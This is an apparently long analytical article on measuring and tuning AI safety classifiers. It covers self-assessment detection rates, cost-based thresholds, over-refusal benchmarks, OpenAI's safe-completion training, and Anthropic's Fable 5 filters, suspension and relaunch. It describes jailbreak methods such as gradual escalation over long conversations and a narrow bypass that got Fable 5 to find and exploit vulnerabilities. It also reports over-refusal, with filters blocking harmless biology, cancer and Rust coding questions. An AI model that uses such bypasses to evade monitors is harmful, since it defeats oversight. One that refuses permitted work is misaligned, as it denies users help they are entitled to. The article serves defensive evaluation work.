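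Reviewers would still see many innocent conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones in every million, or about 13 harmless for each harmful one. Anthropic's probe-based system flagged 0.05% of traffic in its trial, and a filter that refused 1% would annoy 20 times as many people. False alarms matter less when a check is silent than when it blocks, especially if reviewers start with the conversations with the highest priority scores.

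These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, not accuracy, so the real detection rate could be lower or higher than 78%. Suppose the classifier correctly flags 800 of 1,000 harmful conversations, and self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624. If self-assessment misses all of the other 200, its true detection rate is 62%, but if it catches them all, the rate is 82%.

The same problem affects the false positives. If self-assessment flags misuse that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison counts the flag as a mistake, so some of that 1% may be the method's most useful detections. To find out, people would have to read a sample of the conversations on which the two disagree, and also some on which they agree, in case both are wrong in the same way.

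The 78% may also overstate how well Claude flags the harmful requests it answered. The conversations with a harmful request include those in which Claude refused, since the assessment records whether it did. These should be easy to flag because Claude has already declined the request, while those in which it helped are more difficult. If Claude refused 600 of 1,000 harmful requests and later flagged all 600, it would need to flag only 180 of the 400 it answered, or 45%, to reach 78% overall. The actual split may be much more favourable, but a developer who wants to know what self-assessment adds to refusal training should look at the answered requests separately.

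### Unfamiliar harms and large-scale misuse

A chatbot judging for itself can draw on everything it has learned, so it might recognise harms that its trainers did not anticipate. According to Prothom Alo, Anthropic's researchers tested this by leaving examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the training data for self-assessment, and Claude still detected 90% of those threats. ABP Live, an Indian news site, gives the same figure and attributes the result to Claude's general knowledge.

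The 90% is not necessarily better than the 78% on ordinary traffic, because the test conversations may have been easier or the researchers may have counted differently. Fraud and cyberattacks were also not new to Claude, which had presumably read about both in its original training and learned to refuse requests for help with them. The test suggests that a developer can train a model to report some harms without labelled examples of them, which is particularly useful for harms that few labellers can recognise. It does not show how well Claude would detect a kind of misuse it had never encountered in any form.

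In real traffic, self-assessment has found misuse that other methods missed. According to Prothom Alo, in August it flagged more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse, all linked to a single customer. Anthropic reported them to the authorities.

This is a strong argument for running the check, whatever its detection rate. But finding a customer responsible for 100,000 incidents is easier than catching each incident. A check that recognised only 1% of them would still have raised 1,000 flags about the same customer, and reviewing one flag might have uncovered the rest. The check gets only one chance to catch someone who asks a single dangerous question. The discovery therefore shows that self-assessment can find persistent misuse, but it is much weaker evidence that the check can catch isolated requests.

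Self-assessment also helps because it covers more kinds of harm. Anthropic's most carefully tested classifiers are built to detect help with weapons, so they would not normally flag most other abuse, however obvious. Self-assessment can catch such abuse even if it is no harder to fool than those classifiers.

### How often attackers got past self-assessment

People who try to defeat the check are a harder test. Prothom Alo gives results from an internal cybersecurity test at Anthropic:

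| Protection | Attackers' success rate |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79% |
| Self-assessment alone | 54% |
| A separate safeguard that blocks in real time | 25% |

ABP Live also reports the 54% figure, and says that the company does not regard self-assessment as a complete defence against hackers.

Without a safeguard, 79 of every 100 attacks would have succeeded. Self-assessment stopped 25 of those 79 (about 32%), and the blocker stopped 54 (about 68%). If self-assessment had caught 78% of the 79, as it did with potentially harmful conversations on Fable 5, about 17 of every 100 attacks would still have succeeded.

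A shared failure would explain this gap. The attacks that mattered in this test were the ones that got harmful help from the model, and such attacks may often mislead its judgement too. Other explanations are possible. Cyberattacks may be harder to recognise than other misuse, since people who defend networks ask many of the same questions. The testers may have been more skilful than most people who misuse Claude, and the standard for a harmful conversation may have differed. A better experiment would ask both the chatbot that answered and a fresh copy of the same model to judge the same successful attacks. If the fresh copy caught many more, taking part in the conversation would be part of the reason the chatbot misses them.

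The 54% also needs careful reading because self-assessment does not block answers. The test presumably counted an attack as unsuccessful if self-assessment flagged it. On the real service, Anthropic would find out only after those attackers had received their answers. That may help the company stop the next attempt, but it is much less useful when the attacker needs only one answer.

A developer would therefore want to know what self-assessment adds to a blocker. If the two made independent mistakes, about 17% of attacks would get past both. At worst, self-assessment would catch only attacks the blocker had already stopped, and the share getting past both would stay at 25%. At best, it would catch every attack the blocker missed, and none would succeed unnoticed. The separate success rates are consistent with all three cases. Self-assessment has found misuse that other methods missed, so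 the worst case is unlikely for traffic as a whole, but skilled attackers may come closer to it.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

A chatbot's judgement can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many more messages.

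This matters for the dispute over whether the boy bypassed those safeguards. In its filing, OpenAI counts many referrals to crisis services and trusted people. These are evidence that the safeguards often worked, but not that they always did, because a chatbot can give good advice many times and still fail later. Someone who keeps talking for months because he is lonely may encounter such a failure without trying to wear the chatbot down.

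OpenAI attributed the weakening of its model's safeguards in long conversations to its safety training, parts of which may degrade as a conversation grows. One plausible reason is that training examples are shorter than real conversations. A long conversation also gives the model more earlier text to stay consistent with, including any role it has taken on, and the developer's instructions become a smaller share of what it reads. If each message is only slightly more dangerous than the last, there may also be no obvious point at which to refuse.

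Anthropic gave a similar warning in November 2026, writing that people get harmful information out of a model by asking for a little more each time, and that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan). A developer who tests only single requests could therefore miss failures that happen within a few minutes of ordinary use. Anthropic includes extended conversations in its safety tests.

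Measuring the effect is harder than it sounds, because a long conversation gives the chatbot more opportunities to fail even if its safeguards never weaken. Suppose it gives an unsafe answer to 1% of risky messages. Over 50 such messages, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If the failure rate rose to 4% for the last 25 messages, the chance of at least one failure would be about 72%. A developer who counted only how many long conversations went wrong could not tell how much the chatbot's judgement had weakened along the way. To find out, she would need to give the chatbot the same request at the start of a conversation and again after 10, 50 and 200 messages, with different kinds of conversation in between. If harmless small talk weakened its judgement as much as gradual escalation did, the cause would be the length of the conversation.

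If length is the problem, she could remind the chatbot of its instructions from time to time or end very long sessions. A reminder may not help against gradual escalation, because each new message may still look like a small and reasonable step from the last.

Self-assessment runs after every response, so it could in principle detect when a conversation starts to become unsafe. But it relies on the same long conversation that may have weakened the chatbot's safeguards. A developer could instead give a fresh copy of the model the latest exchange and a summary of what came before. The fresh copy would not have taken on a role or agreed to anything earlier in the conversation, but a poor summary might leave out a crucial message. Using a fresh copy would also lose some of the computation saved by the KV cache, so it may make more sense to use one only for very long conversations.

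Anthropic already runs a check for self-harm that is separate from the chatbot's own judgement. *Protecting well being of users* describes a small classifier that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for signs that someone may need support, and directs them to help. The classifier flags possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. A novelist may therefore see an offer of help she does not need, which is a minor inconvenience. Someone who has presented his own situation as a story may also see the offer, even if the chatbot has treated it as fiction.

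## Setting the threshold and measuring the errors

Claude.ai's self-harm classifier ought to fire on fairly weak evidence, because missing a warning sign that may lead to a death is much worse than briefly irritating a novelist with an unneeded offer of help. Once we judge how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, we can calculate the threshold.

### The cost rule

Suppose an exchange has probability *p* of being harmful. Let c_FP be the cost of a wrong block (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). If the developer blocks the exchange, she makes a mistake only if it was legitimate, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If she lets it through, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

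p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If missing a harmful exchange and blocking a harmless one are equally bad, the filter's designer should block whenever harm is more likely than not. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block, she should start blocking when the probability of harm reaches 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The safety margin is then the range between 0.01% and 50%, where an exchange is probably harmless but still worth blocking.

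The rule requires the actual probability that an exchange is harmful, which a classifier's score usually isn't. If half of the training examples were harmful, a score of 90% means roughly that text like this was nine times as common among the harmful examples as among the legitimate ones. On a service where one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, an exchange with that score has about a 9 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, or 0.009%. Under the rule, the developer should let it through.

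A filter designer can also set the threshold without using probabilities, by picking the score that flags a tolerable share of ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. This choice still implies a ratio between the harm of missing an attack and the harm of flagging a normal conversation, even if the designer hasn't calculated it.

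Estimates of how much harm each kind of error does are mostly guesswork. Nearly all misses do no harm, because the user was bluffing, lost interest or couldn't follow the instructions, so the harm from a miss is an average over many harmless outcomes and a few terrible ones. If one miss in a million contributed to a disaster ten billion times as harmful as a wrong block, the average miss would do 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong block. If the rate were one in ten million, the threshold should be ten times as high.

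The harm from a miss also depends on what else an attacker could use. Anthropic starts from this point in a draft scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks of its cybersecurity safeguards from 0 to 4. The scale considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates 0, regardless of the other factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would rate as severe. Today it would rate 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A threshold that was right at a model's launch may therefore be too strict a year later.

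A wrong block does less harm if the user still gets an answer from another model, and more if the same person is blocked repeatedly. The rule doesn't account for this repetition, because it adds up blocks as if each one happened to a different person. A user who gets one wrong refusal a year will forget it, but a virologist who gets forty a day can't use the product. Users may also be charged for a wrong block. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the company charges for some requests it blocks before the model has written anything, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

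### Ten million exchanges a day

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 of them. The figure of 100 is invented because a developer can't learn the real number without finding the exchanges her filter misses. The two false-positive rates below are close to those Anthropic reported for its newest and its original weapons classifiers.

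| False-positive rate | Wrong flags a day | Correct flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 0.38% | about 38,000 | 95 | 0.25% |

A filter can be worth using even if 98 of every 100 flags are wrong. If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong block, the filter's 95 catches prevent as much harm as 950,000 wrong blocks would cause, and it makes only 5,000. By this measure, even the filter with 38,000 wrong flags is far better than no filter.

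That comparison doesn't justify the extra 33,000 wrong flags. They would be justified only if the filter also caught at least four more harmful exchanges a day, out of the five it still misses, and the table shows no additional catches. A developer who asks whether her filter does more good than harm will nearly always conclude that it does, and may keep lowering the threshold long after that has stopped helping. She should ask how many more harmful exchanges the filter would catch with the next thousand flags.

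These precision figures also depend on the invented base rate. If 1,000 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful and the same filter caught 950, precision at the lower false-positive rate would be 16%.

### The safety margin around Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. The company considers that model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and made Fable 5 available to everyone.

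Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. Anthropic later listed what it wanted the cybersecurity classifiers to do:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
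| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow |

Most of the safety margin lies in the third row. Anthropic would prefer to allow much of that work, but a classifier that allowed all of it would also allow some of the second row.

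Anthropic also justifies the margin on the grounds that most jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one particular behaviour. If the filter starts blocking well inside harmless territory, someone who gets just past its boundary will still be making requests that are probably harmless. This is persuasive if a jailbreak moves a user only a short way from safe requests towards dangerous ones, as it does in Anthropic's diagrams. But a technique that conceals what a request is about could let the user make requests anywhere in that range, and a wider margin would not prevent this.

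Users noticed the margin immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch, the service switched him to a weaker model. The question got a normal answer by the time the article was published. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz said standard cancer terminology had set off the filter. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with early access, complained that the guardrails tripped "way too often", Tech Brew reported. Anthropic did not dispute any of this, and had said at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some people.

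IlSoftware.it also mentions speculation that the filter was checking people's earlier conversations as well as their latest message. Anthropic now partly confirms this on its help page. The checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, search results and files, so text that a user didn't write and may not have seen can trigger them.

### Bypass, suspension and relaunch

Within three days of the launch, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, Anthropic received the order to cut off foreign nationals. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

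Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to the statement, the reported technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic also argued that withdrawing every model with this kind of bypass would stop new releases across the industry.

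The cost rule supports that last point. If any miss is unacceptable, c_FN is infinite, the threshold falls to zero, and the filter has to block everything. A government that wants chatbots to exist therefore has to specify how bad a bypass must be before it acts. Anthropic's draft scale is partly an attempt to get a government to specify this.

Anthropic then tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had unlocked nothing dangerous. The company ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in that conclusion. However, it reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and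 Innovation examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not say how much more often.

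If Anthropic's account is right, the new classifier is hard to justify by the harm it prevents. Blocking something that Haiku 4.5 will do anyway prevents almost no harm, and every additional wrong block hinders a legitimate user. But this miss also left the company without its best model for nearly three weeks. A developer's own c_FN includes how governments, newspapers and customers will react to a bypass, which may have little to do with what an attacker could do with it. The government might reply that nobody could be sure on 12 June how far the technique went, and that one known gap is a reason to suspect others. That is a reasonable argument for investigating quickly, but a weaker one for making debugging harder afterwards.

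Developers complained within days. it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* collected reports that the service kept switching to Opus 4.8 during ordinary work, in one case when a user wanted to find unused lines of code. People writing in C, C++ and Rust seemed worst affected, and words such as "vulnerable", "unsafe" and "hook" could apparently trigger the switch. Rust programmers can hardly avoid "unsafe", because it is a keyword. The Reddit posts show what kinds of mistakes the filter made, several of them on tasks that Anthropic lists as benign, but we can't tell from the posts how common these mistakes were, since people whose code went through had no reason to post.

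Anthropic's August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, went in the opposite direction. Retraining a classifier on better rules can in principle reduce wrong blocks without adding misses. Loosening the threshold on the same classifier can't, because it unblocks any attackers who score the same as the legitimate users it frees. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model's launch by weeks or months.

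By September the company listed biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but warned people who do routine security work to expect high fallback rates. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that the safeguards on the newer Fable 5.1 trigger less often. He also gives a rare figure for how much they reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards and 60.9% with the lighter ones that trusted users get.

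### Why the published rates disagree

Published figures for how often Anthropic's filters fire, or how often its models refuse, range from 0.03% to almost 5%, but they are compatible because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 0.03% of traffic | Fable 5 requests affected by one safeguard only, against building rival frontier models |
| 0.05% of exchanges | Claude Sonnet 4.5 exchanges that the weapons classifiers flagged in a silent trial in December 2025 |
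| 0.05% of benign test prompts | Harmless prompts on sensitive topics that Sonnet 4.5 itself refused |
| Less than 5% of sessions | Fable 5 sessions with at least one fallback, for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model |

Fortune (2026) gave the 0.03% figure in an article about the safeguard against rival models, which at first weakened answers without telling the user. A reader could easily take it as the rate for Fable 5's filters as a whole. The 5% figure comes from Anthropic's launch announcement and is much closer to that, but it counts sessions, and a session can contain a great many exchanges. If a filter flagged 0.05% of exchanges at random, the share of 100-exchange sessions that it would interrupt at least once is

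1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

So "0.05% of exchanges" and "just under 5% of sessions" could describe the same filter. A company could truthfully publish either number, and readers would come away with very different impressions. Here, though, the 0.05% comes from an older model and a filter for a narrower set of harms.

An average flag rate also doesn't show who gets flagged. The first version of Fable 5's system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that the 0.03% of traffic affected by the safeguard would come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic each, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of what they sent. (They probably send more than average, which would lower the share.) The company's 5% figure and the flood of complaints can both be accurate, although IlSoftware.it contrasts them as if one had to be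 wrong. A toxicologist may get a fallback on almost every request even if someone who uses Fable 5 to plan holidays never gets one.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes several outside organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the service refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. The rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. An evaluator who didn't check which model had answered would have published Opus 4.8's score as Fable 5's.

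All of these figures except the one for benign test prompts include correct flags as well as false ones. But harmful exchanges are so rare that the share of ordinary traffic a filter flags is very close to its false-positive rate.

### Finding the wrong blocks

A developer can therefore measure the overall false positive rate easily, by running the filter on real traffic and counting the flags, without labelling anything. On 10 million exchanges a day, a rate of 0.05% produces about 5,000 flags, and chance alone would rarely move that count by more than 3%. She can also run a new filter silently beside the old one and read a sample of the exchanges on which they disagree, to see which kinds of request the new filter would start or stop blocking.

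She can't rely on complaints for this, because many people who are wrongly blocked rephrase or leave. She also needs a record of the exchanges. For Fable 5 and models of similar ability, Anthropic requires businesses to let it keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives.

Traffic data is less helpful for finding wrongly blocked requests from small groups such as toxicologists, who barely affect the overall error rate and may have stopped using the chatbot before anyone measured it. To find these errors, developers write harmless prompts that look suspicious.

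Two sets of this kind became standard. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues first released in 2023, has 250 safe prompts in ten groups. Many of these prompts use words with a harmless second meaning, such as "killing" a computer process. XSTest also includes 200 unsafe prompts, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, has about 80,000 prompts generated by a language model, including a harder subset of roughly 1,000.

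Fixed sets like these wear out as models improve. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that a prompt which a model always or never passes reveals little about it, and that the most informative prompts are those it passes about half the time. They build on the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

chance of passing = σ(θ − β)

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the prompt, and σ is the same function that turns a probe's score into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher and to over 99% when ability is five units higher, so an evaluator would then need hundreds of attempts to see one failure.

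Wang and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each prompt by running it 40 times on each of nine reference models. For over-refusal, they combined 1,500 plain requests with 52 features that tend to provoke refusals, taken from existing tests including XSTest and OR-Bench. If a new model finds the existing prompts too easy or too hard, a search program makes new combinations, favours those that the model passes about half the time, and places them on the same difficulty scale. The researchers measure refusal of harmful requests in the same way, so a developer could see whether a model answers more harmless questions only because it now answers everything.

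A separate classifier normally gives the same score every time it reads the same text, so a developer would have to adapt this search to look for harmless prompts that score just above or below the threshold. She also shouldn't report the failure rate on such prompts as the filter's error rate. The search looks for prompts that fail half the time, so a rate of about 50% shows only that the search worked.

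RefusalBench, a leaderboard from 2026, combines both errors into one score: the share of 75 dangerous prompts that a model refuses minus the share of 235 benign prompts that it refuses. This is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, which the total variation distance limits. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2 both score 0.01 because they hardly refuse any prompts.

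The score guards well against one-sided tests, but it is a poor guide to setting a threshold because it gives a percentage point of either error the same weight. On the service with 10 million exchanges a day, one point of detection is one harmful exchange, and one point of false positives is 100,000 legitimate ones. Even if a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong block, the point of false positives does ten times as much harm as the point of detection. The choice of judges can also affect results. RefusalBench uses a panel of language models to decide what counts as a refusal, and it used a different panel for Claude Opus 4.8 than for earlier models, so small gaps between Opus 4.8 and those models may not mean much.

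Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also introduced harder safeguard tests that February, and Anthropic has reported on harder harmful and harder benign requests separately. A result still covers only what the test contains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Anthropic published it on the day it launched a new biology filter that would stop a question about protein. The prompts did not test that filter, so a customer who read only the summary would have been surprised by the block.

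The company's later advice on building safety evaluations is to judge a response by whether it makes harm more or less likely, which affects how testers should count errors. A chatbot can give a nurse nothing useful without explicitly refusing, so a program that searches for "I can't help with that" will miss some wrongly blocked requests. The advice to test long conversations also applies to false positives, because a harmless question may pass on its own but be blocked after the user has uploaded a file full of security terms.

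### How many harmless prompts are enough

Suppose a filter passes all 1,000 of the benign prompts in a test. Its false-positive rate could still be above zero, because a filter that blocks one prompt in 2,000 would usually get through 1,000 without a mistake. To find the highest rate that fits the result, one asks what rate would produce no errors only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

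With 1,000 prompts, the bound is about 0.3%. For the invented service with 10 million exchanges a day, an error-free result on 1,000 prompts is compatible with up to 30,000 wrong blocks a day. To show that the rate is at most 0.05%, the filter has to pass about 6,000 prompts without an error. If it makes one error, the developer needs about 9,500 prompts.

| Benign prompts, no wrong blocks | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
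|---|---|
| 235 (the benign prompts in RefusalBench) | 1.3% |
| 250 (the safe prompts in XSTest) | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and come from the population the developer cares about. If she makes 6,000 prompts by rewording 60 originals, the filter may treat all the versions of each one alike, and the test may provide little more information than 60 prompts would. XSTest's prompts are also harder than ordinary traffic. A filter that blocks 1% of them probably blocks a much smaller share of everyday requests, so a test set of any size can't replace production data for estimating the overall rate.

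Comparing two filters takes even more harmless exchanges. To tell a false-positive rate of 0.05% from one of 0.04% with reasonable confidence, a developer would need roughly 700,000 per filter. No hand-written test is that large, but a busy service handles that many within hours.

### Measuring the misses

Harmful exchanges are too rare for a developer to measure the filter's detection rate the same way. If she collects 100 of them and the filter catches 95, the true detection rate for exchanges like these could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Her collection will also be limited to the kinds of exchanges she already knew how to find, so she needs red-teaming to discover others.

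Red-teamers look for whatever works, so their success rate doesn't estimate how often attackers succeed. It makes more sense to report what they achieved and how much effort it took. Before Fable 5's launch, a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic also had an automated attacker try to complete simple hacking tasks over 400 turns, starting again or going back whenever the filter blocked it. In this test, Anthropic found Fable 5 more resistant than its earlier models.

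The Amazon report is consistent with those results, because most of that testing looked for techniques that unlock many dangerous behaviours, and Amazon's researchers found one that, on Anthropic's account, unlocked a harmless behaviour. But it showed within three days that "no universal jailbreaks" did not mean "no jailbreaks". Developers should say in advance which kinds of bypass their testers are looking for and which they will tolerate. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

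The sample-size rule also applies to repairs. To show that a filter now blocks a technique more than 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts, all of them blocked. Those attempts also have to vary as much as an attacker's would. Three hundred copies of the reported prompt would show only that the filter blocks that prompt, and an attacker who finds it blocked will change the wording.

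## Choosing the response when the filter is unsure

A threshold sorts requests into two groups, but a developer can respond in more than two ways. If someone asks how to open a padlock quietly, the chatbot can refuse, ask what happened, answer in part, or end the conversation, or the service can pass the question to a weaker model.

| Response | What a legitimate user loses | What a malicious user gets |
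|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The whole answer | Only the knowledge that this wording fails |
| Clarifying question | Some time | A chance to make up a reason |
| Limited answer | The withheld detail | General information, which may still be useful |
| Fallback | Some quality | Whatever the weaker model can and will provide |
| Ending the conversation | The answer and the rest of the conversation | Nothing, until he opens a new chat |

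Refusing gives a burglar very little, but if 999 of every 1,000 people who ask own the padlock, it also denies help to those 999 owners. The responses in the middle of the table are meant to help more owners without helping the burglar much more.

### Clarifying questions

A clarifying question helps a filter only if honest and malicious users answer it differently. The user's reply can distinguish the two groups better than the first message did, but a burglar who asks how to open a locked door and guesses why the chatbot is questioning him will say that he has lost his key. The question will catch some careless burglars, but every homeowner who asks for the same help will have to spend time answering it.

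Asking about the task is more useful than asking about the motive. If a user wants to open their padlock and doesn't mind destroying it, the chatbot can suggest bolt cutters instead of explaining how to pick it.

Users often explain their purpose without being asked when the first answer is too cautious. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) measures how much help people regain this way. Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the most useful answers after users clarified a benign purpose, but its harmfulness rose four times as much as that of Claude Haiku 4.5, which regained less usefulness. GPT-5-mini scored well after clarification partly by repeating what it had already said.

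A developer can tell a chatbot to ask more questions by changing its system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different instructions. They measured how well each model's refusals distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones, and separately how readily it refused in general. The instructions mostly changed how readily the models refused. A model with the average scores they found under instructions to answer directly would refuse about 75% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones. Under instructions to refuse, it would refuse about 82% and 6% if its ability to tell them apart stayed the same. A system prompt therefore works much like a classifier's threshold, but less precisely.

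Models told to ask about unclear requests were slightly worse at telling unsafe requests from safe ones than models told to answer directly. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because it counted a clarifying question in reply to an unsafe request as a failure to refuse, even if the model had revealed nothing harmful. The three leading commercial models faced only 28 to 30 requests each, while the ten open models faced 850, so the result is better evidence about the open models.

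### How safe-completion training works

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes OpenAI's way of training a chatbot to give limited answers. The paper opens with a failure of refusal training. The researchers gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused to say anything useful when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. GPT-5, which had the new training, withheld the details even when the request sounded harmless. It referred the user to professional safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

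The training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a request with the relevant safety policy and works out an answer. A second model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the chatbot on the remaining reasoning and answers but leaves out the policy, so the chatbot learns to apply it from memory. These examples teach it to choose among a full answer, general guidance without operational detail (the safe completion proper) and a refusal that offers alternatives.

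In the second stage, the chatbot writes its own answers and scoring models grade them. Training makes answers with a high reward more likely. The reward is

r = h × s

Here *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something else that serves the user's goals. A serious violation of the policy gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one gets something in between. With some invented scores, the reward works like this:

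| Answer to a dual-use request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General guidance with alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Detailed guidance that slightly breaks the policy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

OpenAI's choice to multiply the scores matters because adding them would give the dangerous instructions 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, which would favor the refusal only slightly.

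The last row shows a weakness in the method. Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores allows some safety to be traded for helpfulness, so an answer that slightly breaks the policy can beat one that follows it completely. How often this happens depends on how harshly the scoring model penalises borderline violations. Yuan and colleagues, however, describe the method as maximising helpfulness within the limits of the policy.

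OpenAI also changed the policy itself. The old rule on wrongdoing required the model to refuse anything that sought or closely resembled advice on committing a crime. Under the new rule, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The chatbot may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a usable guide. If a user openly says he wants to hurt someone, it should refuse even general information. That exception stops only people who announce their plans, but it hardly affects legitimate users.

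### Safe completion compared with refusal training

For a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, using the same architecture and amount of safety training and varying only the kind. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. A reasoning model judged whether each answer was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

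| Apparent intent of the prompt | Safety, controlled comparison | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled comparison | Safety, GPT-5 over o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Some gain |
| Dual-use | Better | Small gain | 9 percentage points |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 percentage points |

The improvement on dual-use prompts is the best evidence for the method, because it appears in the controlled comparison and these are the prompts the method was meant for. The 10 points on malicious prompts are weaker evidence. Changing only the safety training made little difference there, so much of that gain may come from other improvements in GPT-5. (Yuan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that stronger models learn the method better.)

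The rating scale also makes the large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts less surprising. It gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2, so a model could gain a full point by adding advice to every refusal.

The new models' unsafe answers were usually less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safety was about equal and helpfulness rose by roughly half a point.

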